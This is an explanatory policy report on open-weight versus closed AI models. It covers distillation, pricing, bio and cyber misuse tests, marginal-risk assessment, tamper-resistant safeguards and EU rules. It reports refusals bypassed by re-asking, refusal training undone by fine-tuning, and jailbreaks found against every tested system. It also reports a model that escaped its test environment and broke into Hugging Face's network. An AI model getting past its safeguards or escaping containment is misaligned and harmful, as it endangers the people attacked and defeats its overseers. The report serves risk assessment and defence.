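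Distillation probably copies some abilities better than others. Pachocki describes two stages of training. A model first learns to predict an enormous body of text, which creates its underlying abilities, and further training then brings those abilities out. Mowshowitz judged that Kimi K3 was closer to the best closed models in the second stage than in the first. We would expect this if distillation helped, because a model's answers mostly show how it uses its abilities.

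A follower that relies on distillation needs a leader that keeps selling better models. If the first company to have a superintelligence used it only internally, outsiders could not query it, and distillation would stop working just when, according to the first-mover argument, it is needed most. Followers are not completely dependent on the leader, though. When a computer can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming, a model can practise on its own and may overtake the model it learned from.

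### What openness has changed so far

Open models have helped make AI much cheaper. Three years ago, a model about as good as GPT-4 cost roughly $20 per million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Business Standard (2026) reports Mozilla's finding that the price has since fallen to about $0.40. Mozilla credits open models with much of the drop, because Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models pushed prices down within a few months in 2024 and competitors had to respond. Better chips and more efficient software would have lowered prices anyway, so open models can't account for the whole drop.

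Open models account for about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of models, and they earned 4% of its revenue between May and September 2025. Mozilla uses these figures to estimate open models' share of real-world AI use and revenue, but they leave out people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from Anthropic. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also cites Mozilla's report but puts the share of use at 20%.

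Revenue affects who holds power because developers can spend it on chips and research for the next generation of models. If open models handled a third of the tokens for 4% of the revenue, closed models earned about 12 times as much per token. If open models handled 20% of the tokens for that same 4%, closed models earned six times as much. Either way, customers still paid far more per token for closed models. Cheap open models have therefore limited what a leading company can charge for older abilities without taking away its best source of income.

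American companies also use open-weight models, including Chinese ones. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was fast, cheap and good enough, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Several people at other organisations told the same publication that they could not use Chinese models because of legal requirements or the effect on their brand. By August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open-weight, and seven of those came from China. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, finds that companies decide task by task whether to pay for a closed model.

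Openness also protects customers from losing access. Alexander argues that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open, and contrasts "free yeomen" with "corporate serfs". The June order against Anthropic cut off every Fable customer in one evening. A company running its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it, whatever the developer or the American government decided.

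That independence has limits. A company that rents its chips can lose them, and then it has the model's weights but no way to use them. It also has no right to the next version. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Meta, said in the same Big Technology article that a few people inside a large company usually decide whether to release a model, and that their decision can change within a week. Meta's own releases support his point. Anyone who downloaded a Llama model still has it, but in the summer of 2026 they could not download Muse Spark.

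### Who would gain from releasing a superintelligence

Suppose the first developer of a superintelligence published its weights at once. Other large technology companies and a few governments could run it at scale within days, because they already own the chips. Smaller companies, universities and poorer countries could run or rent a few copies. They could use these to get expert advice, check the developer's claims about the model, and search it for the hidden loyalties that Davidson and his co-authors fear, which an outsider can hardly do through a paid interface. The developer could no longer charge whatever it liked for that model or decide who may use it.

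This would be a real loss of power, and premise 4 is right to that extent. It would mostly benefit organisations that are already powerful, though a dozen rivals with superintelligence would check one another, while a single owner would have no such rivals. Ordinary people would still depend on those organisations for computing power, much as customers now depend on the developers of closed models.

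Releasing the weights would do less about a lead that the developer can rebuild. In Sytsma's model of two competing blocs, publishing the weights would shrink the technology gap but not the hardware gap, and a bloc with far more hardware can build the next system sooner. If the developer kept that system private, it would again be the only one to have it. The developer would therefore have to publish each new model before it gained much from using it alone, and somebody would have to make sure that it was not keeping a better one.

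## How released models can be misused, and how much risk they add

If a developer published every new model so that nobody could be its sole holder, it would also publish any dangerous abilities the model had. Premise 5 of the first-mover argument is that governments can contain the harm. How hard that would be depends on what downloaded weights let people do that they could not do already. Most of the debate concerns biological weapons and cyberattacks.

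### What a developer gives up

A closed developer can monitor how people use its model and ban those who misuse it. It can also withdraw and repair the model, as Anthropic did with Fable in June 2026. None of this works on a copy running on somebody else's computers. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. Websites that host models can delete dangerous ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, argues that this deters many casual wrongdoers. But determined ones can find another copy or keep their own.

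The safeguards that remain are inside the weights. The main one is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which further training can undo. Researchers are working on protections that are harder to remove. Some attackers would not need to remove the current ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused a task in AISI's cyber tests, and the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

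Releasing a model's weights is both risky and useful because users can then run the model on their own computers, outside the developer's control. A hospital can use an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and a small firm can adapt one to a language that large developers neglect.

### How closed models fail

Closed models also help people who mean harm. By December 2025 AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Companies have made this harder. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next.

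In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that spies had used its model Claude in what Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign that AI carried out almost entirely by itself. Anthropic could detect the campaign and ban the accounts because Claude was running on its service. It could have done neither if the spies had downloaded the model and run it on their own computers.

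Someone could also steal a closed model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to keep out the most capable attackers. A stolen model could be more dangerous than a released one, because the best closed models are stronger and its developer would have had no chance to prepare it for release. But a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself, so it would reach far fewer people than a released model.

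Keeping weights private lowers the risk of misuse but doesn't remove it, because people sometimes trick closed models or steal them. A fair assessment compares an open model with a closed one that has these weaknesses.

### Measuring the added risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a framework for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It has six steps. Here they are for phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving up a password:

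1. Identify the threat. A criminal might use an open-weight model to write a personal, convincing email to each of thousands of people.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Criminals already send such emails, which they write themselves or with other software.
3. List the existing defences. Email providers filter messages, and browsers warn people about suspicious websites.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The emails may be better and cheaper, but the criminal still has to get them past the filters.
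5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition. A second login check, for example, can protect someone who has given away a password.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how many criminals would otherwise have used a closed model.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found most of them incomplete. Working through two examples themselves, they judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could run the same searches. They were more worried about sexual images of real people made without consent, which open image models had made much easier to produce. They made the judgement about software flaws in early 2024, when no model could break into a company network by itself.

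An assessment also needs to specify the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes six attributes for describing attackers, including technical skill, prior knowledge, money and time. These matter because the same model can help some people much more than others. A state with a weapons laboratory already employs experts and may be able to build or steal a model. A complete novice may be unable to act on good advice. The biggest gains may go to people in between, such as a small group that has some scientific training but cannot hire specialists.

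The existing risk is also hard to define. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, the next release adds almost no risk. Every developer except the first can then call its release harmless, and the first can argue that somebody else would have released a similar model within months.

Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can compound. If each release raises the existing risk by 10%, the risk is about 61% higher after five releases (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), and after eight it has more than doubled. An assessor who compared each model only with the one before would approve every release. To notice the total increase, the assessor would have to compare the risk after each release with a fixed baseline, such as its level in 2025.

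This calculation assumes that defences stay the same. If better defences cut the risk by 10% after each release, each round multiplies the risk by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and after five rounds it is about 5% lower than at the start. So a series of releases could be dangerous or fairly safe depending on how fast defences improve, and defences may improve faster against hackers than against biological viruses.

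### What a laboratory trial found about biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports an experiment on whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble parts of the work needed to make a virus from genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone.

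AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. About four people (5.2%) completed them in the group with AI, and about five (6.6%) in the group without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though this could still have been chance. A later analysis of the combined results estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

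The trial is good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about people who already have training, because they may need help with different problems. AISI's tests from around the same time were less reassuring. According to the British government's summary, AI helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before. The findings may differ because the trial and AISI's tests used different tasks.

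Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI studied the risk from open weights by training versions of the larger model to be as harmful as possible and testing them. Zhang reports that this model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well. According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that the altered versions stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high capability.

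These two accounts are compatible, since a release can add some risk and still fall below a threshold. The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. Existing open models were nearly as good, so gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. The increase would have looked larger if OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with the open models available a year earlier.

Models have improved much since the trial. Zhang writes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This reflects the limits of Anthropic's tests and does not show that the model could provide such help. Open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models by months, so anyone can now download a model much more capable than those the novices used.

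A new trial could settle much of the question. It would have to use current open-weight models with their refusals removed, include trained biologists as well as novices, and have enough participants to detect a modest effect. Assessors would also need to know how reliably companies that make DNA to order refuse dangerous orders. If these companies nearly always refuse, a model's advice is less useful to an attacker.

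### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests how well models can hack by having them attack cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. The network is weakly defended and was deliberately built with a way in, and nobody responds to the attack.

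AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, was the first model to complete the range. Kimi K3 completed it once in July, in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights soon afterwards. The table combines AISI's results with those from CAISI (2026).

| Model | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks, out of 10 |
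|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models in July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed a full attack about three months after the first closed model did, though less reliably. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. It was much weaker than the strongest models at turning known software flaws into working attacks. In a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average.

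An unreliable model can still be useful to an attacker who can run it many times. If each independent attempt had a 10% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Attempts can also be cheap: AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert the owner. One success in ten runs also gives only a rough estimate of the true success rate.

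AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), an American security company helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The models started on a computer connected to the network but had no passwords. Their goal was to take control of the research department's Windows systems.

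On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two closed OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

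Several conditions made the attack easier. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI team responded to intrusions. An important Windows protection was off, and a setup mistake gave the models access to internal systems from the start. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

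AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured, and calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from a test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra completed 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category.

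### What a six-month gap gives defenders

OpenAI can monitor and block what its customers do with the Astra models, but nobody could do that for an open-weight model of the same ability. AISI was publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra by late September 2026, so the lag Barry measured for cybersecurity would put an open equivalent in spring 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI also thinks comparable abilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027. The date is uncertain because open models may not repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in 2026.

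AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use those months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The NCSC advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and take old equipment offline if nobody can update or monitor it. Six months is very little time for a hospital or water company that has to replace old machines, though it is plenty for updating a web browser.

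This preparation time exists because today's open-weight models trail the closed ones. If the leading developer published its best model immediately, as some supporters of the first-mover argument want, attackers and defenders would get the new abilities on the same day. The developer could first share the model privately with trusted defenders for six months, but it and its chosen partners would then have the exclusive access that supporters of release want to prevent.

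Criminals already use weaker models. The NCSC has seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers combine software designed for legitimate security testing with cheap open models, or with access to AI systems bought from illegal resellers. Some attacks have made services unavailable or broken into systems.

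These attackers use known flaws and ordinary tools, but they can work faster, for longer and at low cost. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, expects more incidents for the same reason. He argues in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* that AI lets attackers find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a far larger scale, rather than giving them new ways to attack.

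The increase is therefore evidence of misuse, but only part of it involves open models. To work out how much harm open weights added, investigators would have to record which kind of model each attacker used and estimate how many of the attackers using open models would otherwise have bought illegal access to a closed one.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Supporters of open release, including the companies that signed the July 2026 letter, expect wide access to help defenders find and fix software flaws. There is good evidence that AI can help them do this. Bengio and colleagues write that Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025. But Google kept control of Big Sleep, so its success does not show that defenders need open weights.

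Amodei doubts that wide access favours defenders. In Anthropic's reply to the letter, he worried that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting people against it would take years even in the best case. He gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

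The argument is persuasive because much of defence is not research. Suppose research makes up three quarters of an attacker's work and one quarter of a defender's. If AI makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else, the attacker's total time falls by about two thirds and the defender's by less than a quarter. The defender still has to test a vaccine, manufacture it and get it to millions of people. Some biological defences, such as screening DNA orders and watching for outbreaks, do not require a new vaccine, and improving them could change the balance. Bengio and colleagues cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

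Software is easier to defend in that a company can send a finished patch to millions of computers within hours. It can also check its code with a new model before selling the product, so an attacker who later runs the same model may find nothing left to exploit. But Zhang notes that defenders have to protect against every weakness, since an attacker needs only one. Defenders may also hesitate to let unreliable AI tools change important systems. Zhang cites an early survey in which experts tended to think AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term.

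According to Booz Allen, in July 2026 an AI model found previously unknown flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. That organisation was Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing open models, and it used an open-weight model to defend itself. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, cites the incident as an example of how useful they can be.

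Accounts conflict about which model carried out the attack. Cato names Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI has written that its then-unreleased model Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face", which suggests that another OpenAI model was. On either account, the model came from a closed developer, and keeping its weights private did not prevent the attack.

The incident shows that an open-weight model can help a real victim. A company can run one on its own computers without sending details of the break-in to anyone else, and no outside filter will block the company's questions about the attacker's code. Closed models can be less convenient for this work, because classifiers like Fable's also block some harmless requests.

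One incident cannot show whether open models help defenders more often than attackers. Hugging Face's staff know open models unusually well, and a hospital or town council might not have been able to use one in an emergency. A closed model with fewer restrictions for approved defenders might have worked just as well. The incident also provides no evidence about how often criminals succeed with open models, because the attacker didn't use one.

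After a capable model is released, the most useful evidence on cyberattacks would be how long attackers take to exploit the flaws it can find and how long most organisations take to fix them. If the repairs usually come first, wide access probably favours defenders. AISI could also repeat Zero Energy with a security team that uses the same model as the attacker. In biology, researchers would have to compare how much a model speeds up an attack with how much it speeds up the slowest parts of the response, such as producing and distributing a vaccine.

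Amodei wants developers to answer these questions through rigorous testing before release. David Krueger, an AI researcher whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but cannot show that it is safe. If tests miss a dangerous ability in a closed model, the developer can withdraw the model after the first attack, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people.

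## Whether safeguards can survive inside released weights

Nobody can withdraw released weights, so any safeguard inside them has to survive whatever people do to them later. Since 2025, researchers have looked for safeguards more durable than training a model to refuse, mostly by changing what it learns in the first place.

### Refusing and not knowing

A language model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of its training. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests in a much shorter stage, which teaches it to withhold certain answers but leaves most of the underlying knowledge intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who compared the effect of this later training to a wrapper around the model's original abilities. Anyone who trains the model a little further can remove the wrapper without having to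 teach the model anything new.

Developers can also try to erase knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, but this has proved almost as fragile. O'Brien and colleagues write that a few hundred further training steps or fewer, each a single adjustment of the weights, consistently undo the existing methods. Harmless training can have the same effect. In their tests, one of the best methods soon failed when they trained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

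If a model has never seen the dangerous material, an attacker has to find the text and train the model on it. This takes more work, but only one person has to do it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that altering the largest models requires a lot of computing power and skill, but that an altered copy can then spread to many users.

### Leaving the material out

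O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AISI, tested this idea on biology. They listed terms that often appear in texts about dangerous pathogens, and a program flagged every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

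The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered text and one on all of the text. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, scoring close to chance on the harder version of the test, but showed no overall loss in abilities outside biology. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, more than ten times as much as models with protections added after pretraining.

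That is still a small amount of training, equal to about 0.06% of the text the models originally learned from. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get than the computing time. The collection they used and its test questions cost their makers more than $200,000, and the collection contained only fairly harmless material.

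Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering in a case where the missing data is easy to find. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of sentences, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them openly. The researchers trained such models with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. But most viral sequences are public, and further training on them restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. Filtering gives much better protection when the missing data is hard to get.

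Mildly filtering the training data may achieve very little. OpenAI removed some hazardous text before training gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI trained without halving the biology data, and found the two about equally good at biology.

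### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also train a model so that later changes have less effect. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. Researchers can strengthen it by disturbing the model's internal signals during training to provoke harmful answers, then training against those answers. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, both versions worked about as well as filtering at first, but they failed much sooner than filtering once somebody trained the model further. O'Brien and colleagues did not test a related method that simulates an attacker during training, partly because earlier studies had found that it resisted further training poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

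Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got better results by starting during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and first removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model as good at predicting medical papers as a model trained on unfiltered text. The table gives these amounts in millions of tokens.

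| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the attack on the largest model about 20 times as long, and its advantage grew with model size. But that attack still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and attacks eventually succeeded against every model.

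The largest model remained almost as good as an unfiltered one at predicting general text, but it lost some knowledge of biology. Its error on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone, so most of that increase came from the filter. Its error on medical questions rose by 4.09.

The methods are hard to compare because researchers attack them in different ways. *Deep Ignorance* and *DETER* used different models, subjects and measures of success, so their token counts don't show which method is stronger. *TamperBench* (2026) aims to fix this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models.

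### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also withholds the knowledge from people with a good use for it, unless the developer pays to train a second, unfiltered model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both versions from one training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic.

One method adds small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the training program always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the shared core only some of the time. When the model trains on ordinary text, the program adjusts the core and sometimes switches on a module at random, so that the core learns to work with or without it. Much of the specialist knowledge ends up in the modules. The developer can then delete a module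 and publish the rest. With four modules, a single training run can produce 16 versions of the model, each with a different combination of subjects.

Roland and colleagues first tried this on children's stories, treating a few topics as restricted. They scored each ability as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same result. On general stories, the modular model scored 0.94 and filtered models scored 0.96. On one restricted topic, the modular model scored 0.61 with that topic's module switched off, and a filtered model scored 0.65. These last two scores are well above zero because a model can learn much about any story from other stories.

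They then trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The modular model again did about as well as separately filtered ones. When the researchers labelled only half the training data by subject, the modular method removed the restricted knowledge better than filtering did, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.85. This could be a major advantage in practice, since nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. In tests with up to 5 billion weights, removal became more thorough as the models grew.

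After the researchers removed a module, the model resisted relearning the subject about as well as a filtered model did. But they used only about half a million tokens for each subject, about 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues did. They also did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into a useful assistant. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. Amodei nevertheless called modular training promising in Anthropic's July reply to the open letter.

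Other work also suggests that developers should separate hazardous knowledge early. In *Pristine Models* (2026), isolating unsafe concepts during pretraining worked better than trying to remove them from a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge in a pretrained model into new parts that the developer can cut out, but the method still needs a round of unlearning to clean up what stays behind.

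Modular release complicates the first-mover argument because the public gets a safer model while the developer keeps the complete one. If the missing modules contain the abilities that confer power, the developer still has exclusive control of those abilities.

### Testing the worst version others could make

A developer can also test before release how dangerous a model becomes once someone removes its protections, as OpenAI did with the larger gpt-oss model. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, and its refusals fell to almost zero while it kept its general abilities. They trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

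In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3, a leading closed OpenAI model, on one of four main tests and below it on the other three. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered model did very well on written questions but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

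Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered gpt-oss with the best open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest, though often by a small margin. It clearly beat all three only on a new test of how well models troubleshoot experiments. OpenAI had not trained the other models to be harmful, and they might have scored higher if it had, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk.

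In cybersecurity, the extra training made no clear difference. No model, including o3, took over any of five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's own Safety Advisory Group judged that the altered models stayed below High in both fields.

METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI would not disclose its thresholds for High capability, so outsiders cannot tell how close gpt-oss came. The review was also narrow. For example, METR did not consider a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the result for others to build on.

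Such a test covers only the methods the developer thought of and could use at the time. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better software tools, or putting back the biology texts they had filtered out, might have made the model more dangerous. Attackers will still be able to download gpt-oss later, when they have better tools and stronger models to help them.

### Supplying what the model lacks

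A model can use dangerous information it never learned in training if someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the passages, but every combination of protections failed when the researchers both supplied the text and trained the model further. They point out that people who can find a text can also read it, which limits how much the model helps them. That limit is weaker if the model can understand the text and plan from it much better than the user can.

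Defining what to remove is also hard. Vaccine researchers need to know how viruses spread and change, and a filter that removes this knowledge removes it for them as well as for people who would misuse it. A developer could give a hospital the full version of a modular model through a supervised service, but the hospital would then lose the privacy of running the model on its own computers.

Cybersecurity is harder still, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing or repairing one. In the gpt-oss tests, the cybersecurity failures came mostly from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. Developers are working to fix these weaknesses for ordinary customers, and by July 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3 could complete a full attack on a different simulated network. The cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues built does not solve this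 problem, because it learned from research papers while general programming stayed in the model's core. They found that removing the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but they did not test whether the model could still break into a computer.

Filtering also seems to do little to prevent harmful behaviour that requires no special knowledge, such as writing abuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works best for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents.

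### Where a safe open release is plausible

The strongest argument for releasing a model is that even its most dangerous modified version cannot do serious harm. OpenAI made this argument reasonably well for gpt-oss in August 2025, although it kept its thresholds secret. Fewer new models will meet this standard as their abilities improve, and Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's High capability level.

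For more capable models, strict filtering could plausibly keep specialised biological knowledge from novices who have neither the missing texts nor the skill to retrain a model. To support that claim, a developer would have to attack the filtered model with both further training and supplied texts, which together defeated every protection O'Brien and colleagues tried. Nobody has shown that filtering would stop a trained group that already has the data. Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger than the largest language model in these experiments.

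No comparable protection exists against cyberattacks. A developer that releases a model with strong programming skills has to assume that attackers will get those skills too, and rely on defenders to fix their systems before attackers exploit them.

A superintelligent system would be harder to protect in either field. Filtering training data works only if the model cannot deduce what the developer left out, and a system better than the best human scientists probably could. To contain the harm from releasing such a system, as premise 5 requires, governments would need controls outside the weights, for example on the chips that run it or on the materials needed for a biological weapon.

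## How present laws and official tests treat open and closed models

Few governments have built controls of that kind into their AI laws. Existing laws mostly regulate developers, who must test their models, publish safety plans and report accidents. Some require less of developers that release their models' weights, and according to press reports, the American federal government excludes such developers from its testing scheme.

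### The parts of a rule

A rule for powerful models needs a trigger that determines whom it covers. Lawmakers can base the trigger on the amount of computing used in training, the abilities that testers measure, or the size of the company.

A developer can estimate the amount of computation used in training before training starts. The usual estimate is six arithmetic operations for each weight in use and each token of training text, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model that uses 400 billion weights at a time and trains on 50 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. This figure is only an indirect measure of what the model can do, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. Tests measure dangerous abilities more directly, but they can't be run until the model exists, and they can miss some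 of those abilities. A threshold based on revenue exempts small companies, however capable their models are.

The rest of the rule sets out what the developer has to do, who checks, and what happens if it doesn't comply.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has two levels of duties for general-purpose models, its term for models that can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, any company that puts a new one on the European market has had to do four things:

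- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give other companies that build on the model the information they need
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

The second level is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities or its number of users. Developers of models at this level must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

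Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties on the list. To qualify, they have to publish the weights and a description of the model's design, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence that restricts commercial use does not count. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open restricts commercial use, so Meta probably couldn't claim the exemption for that model.

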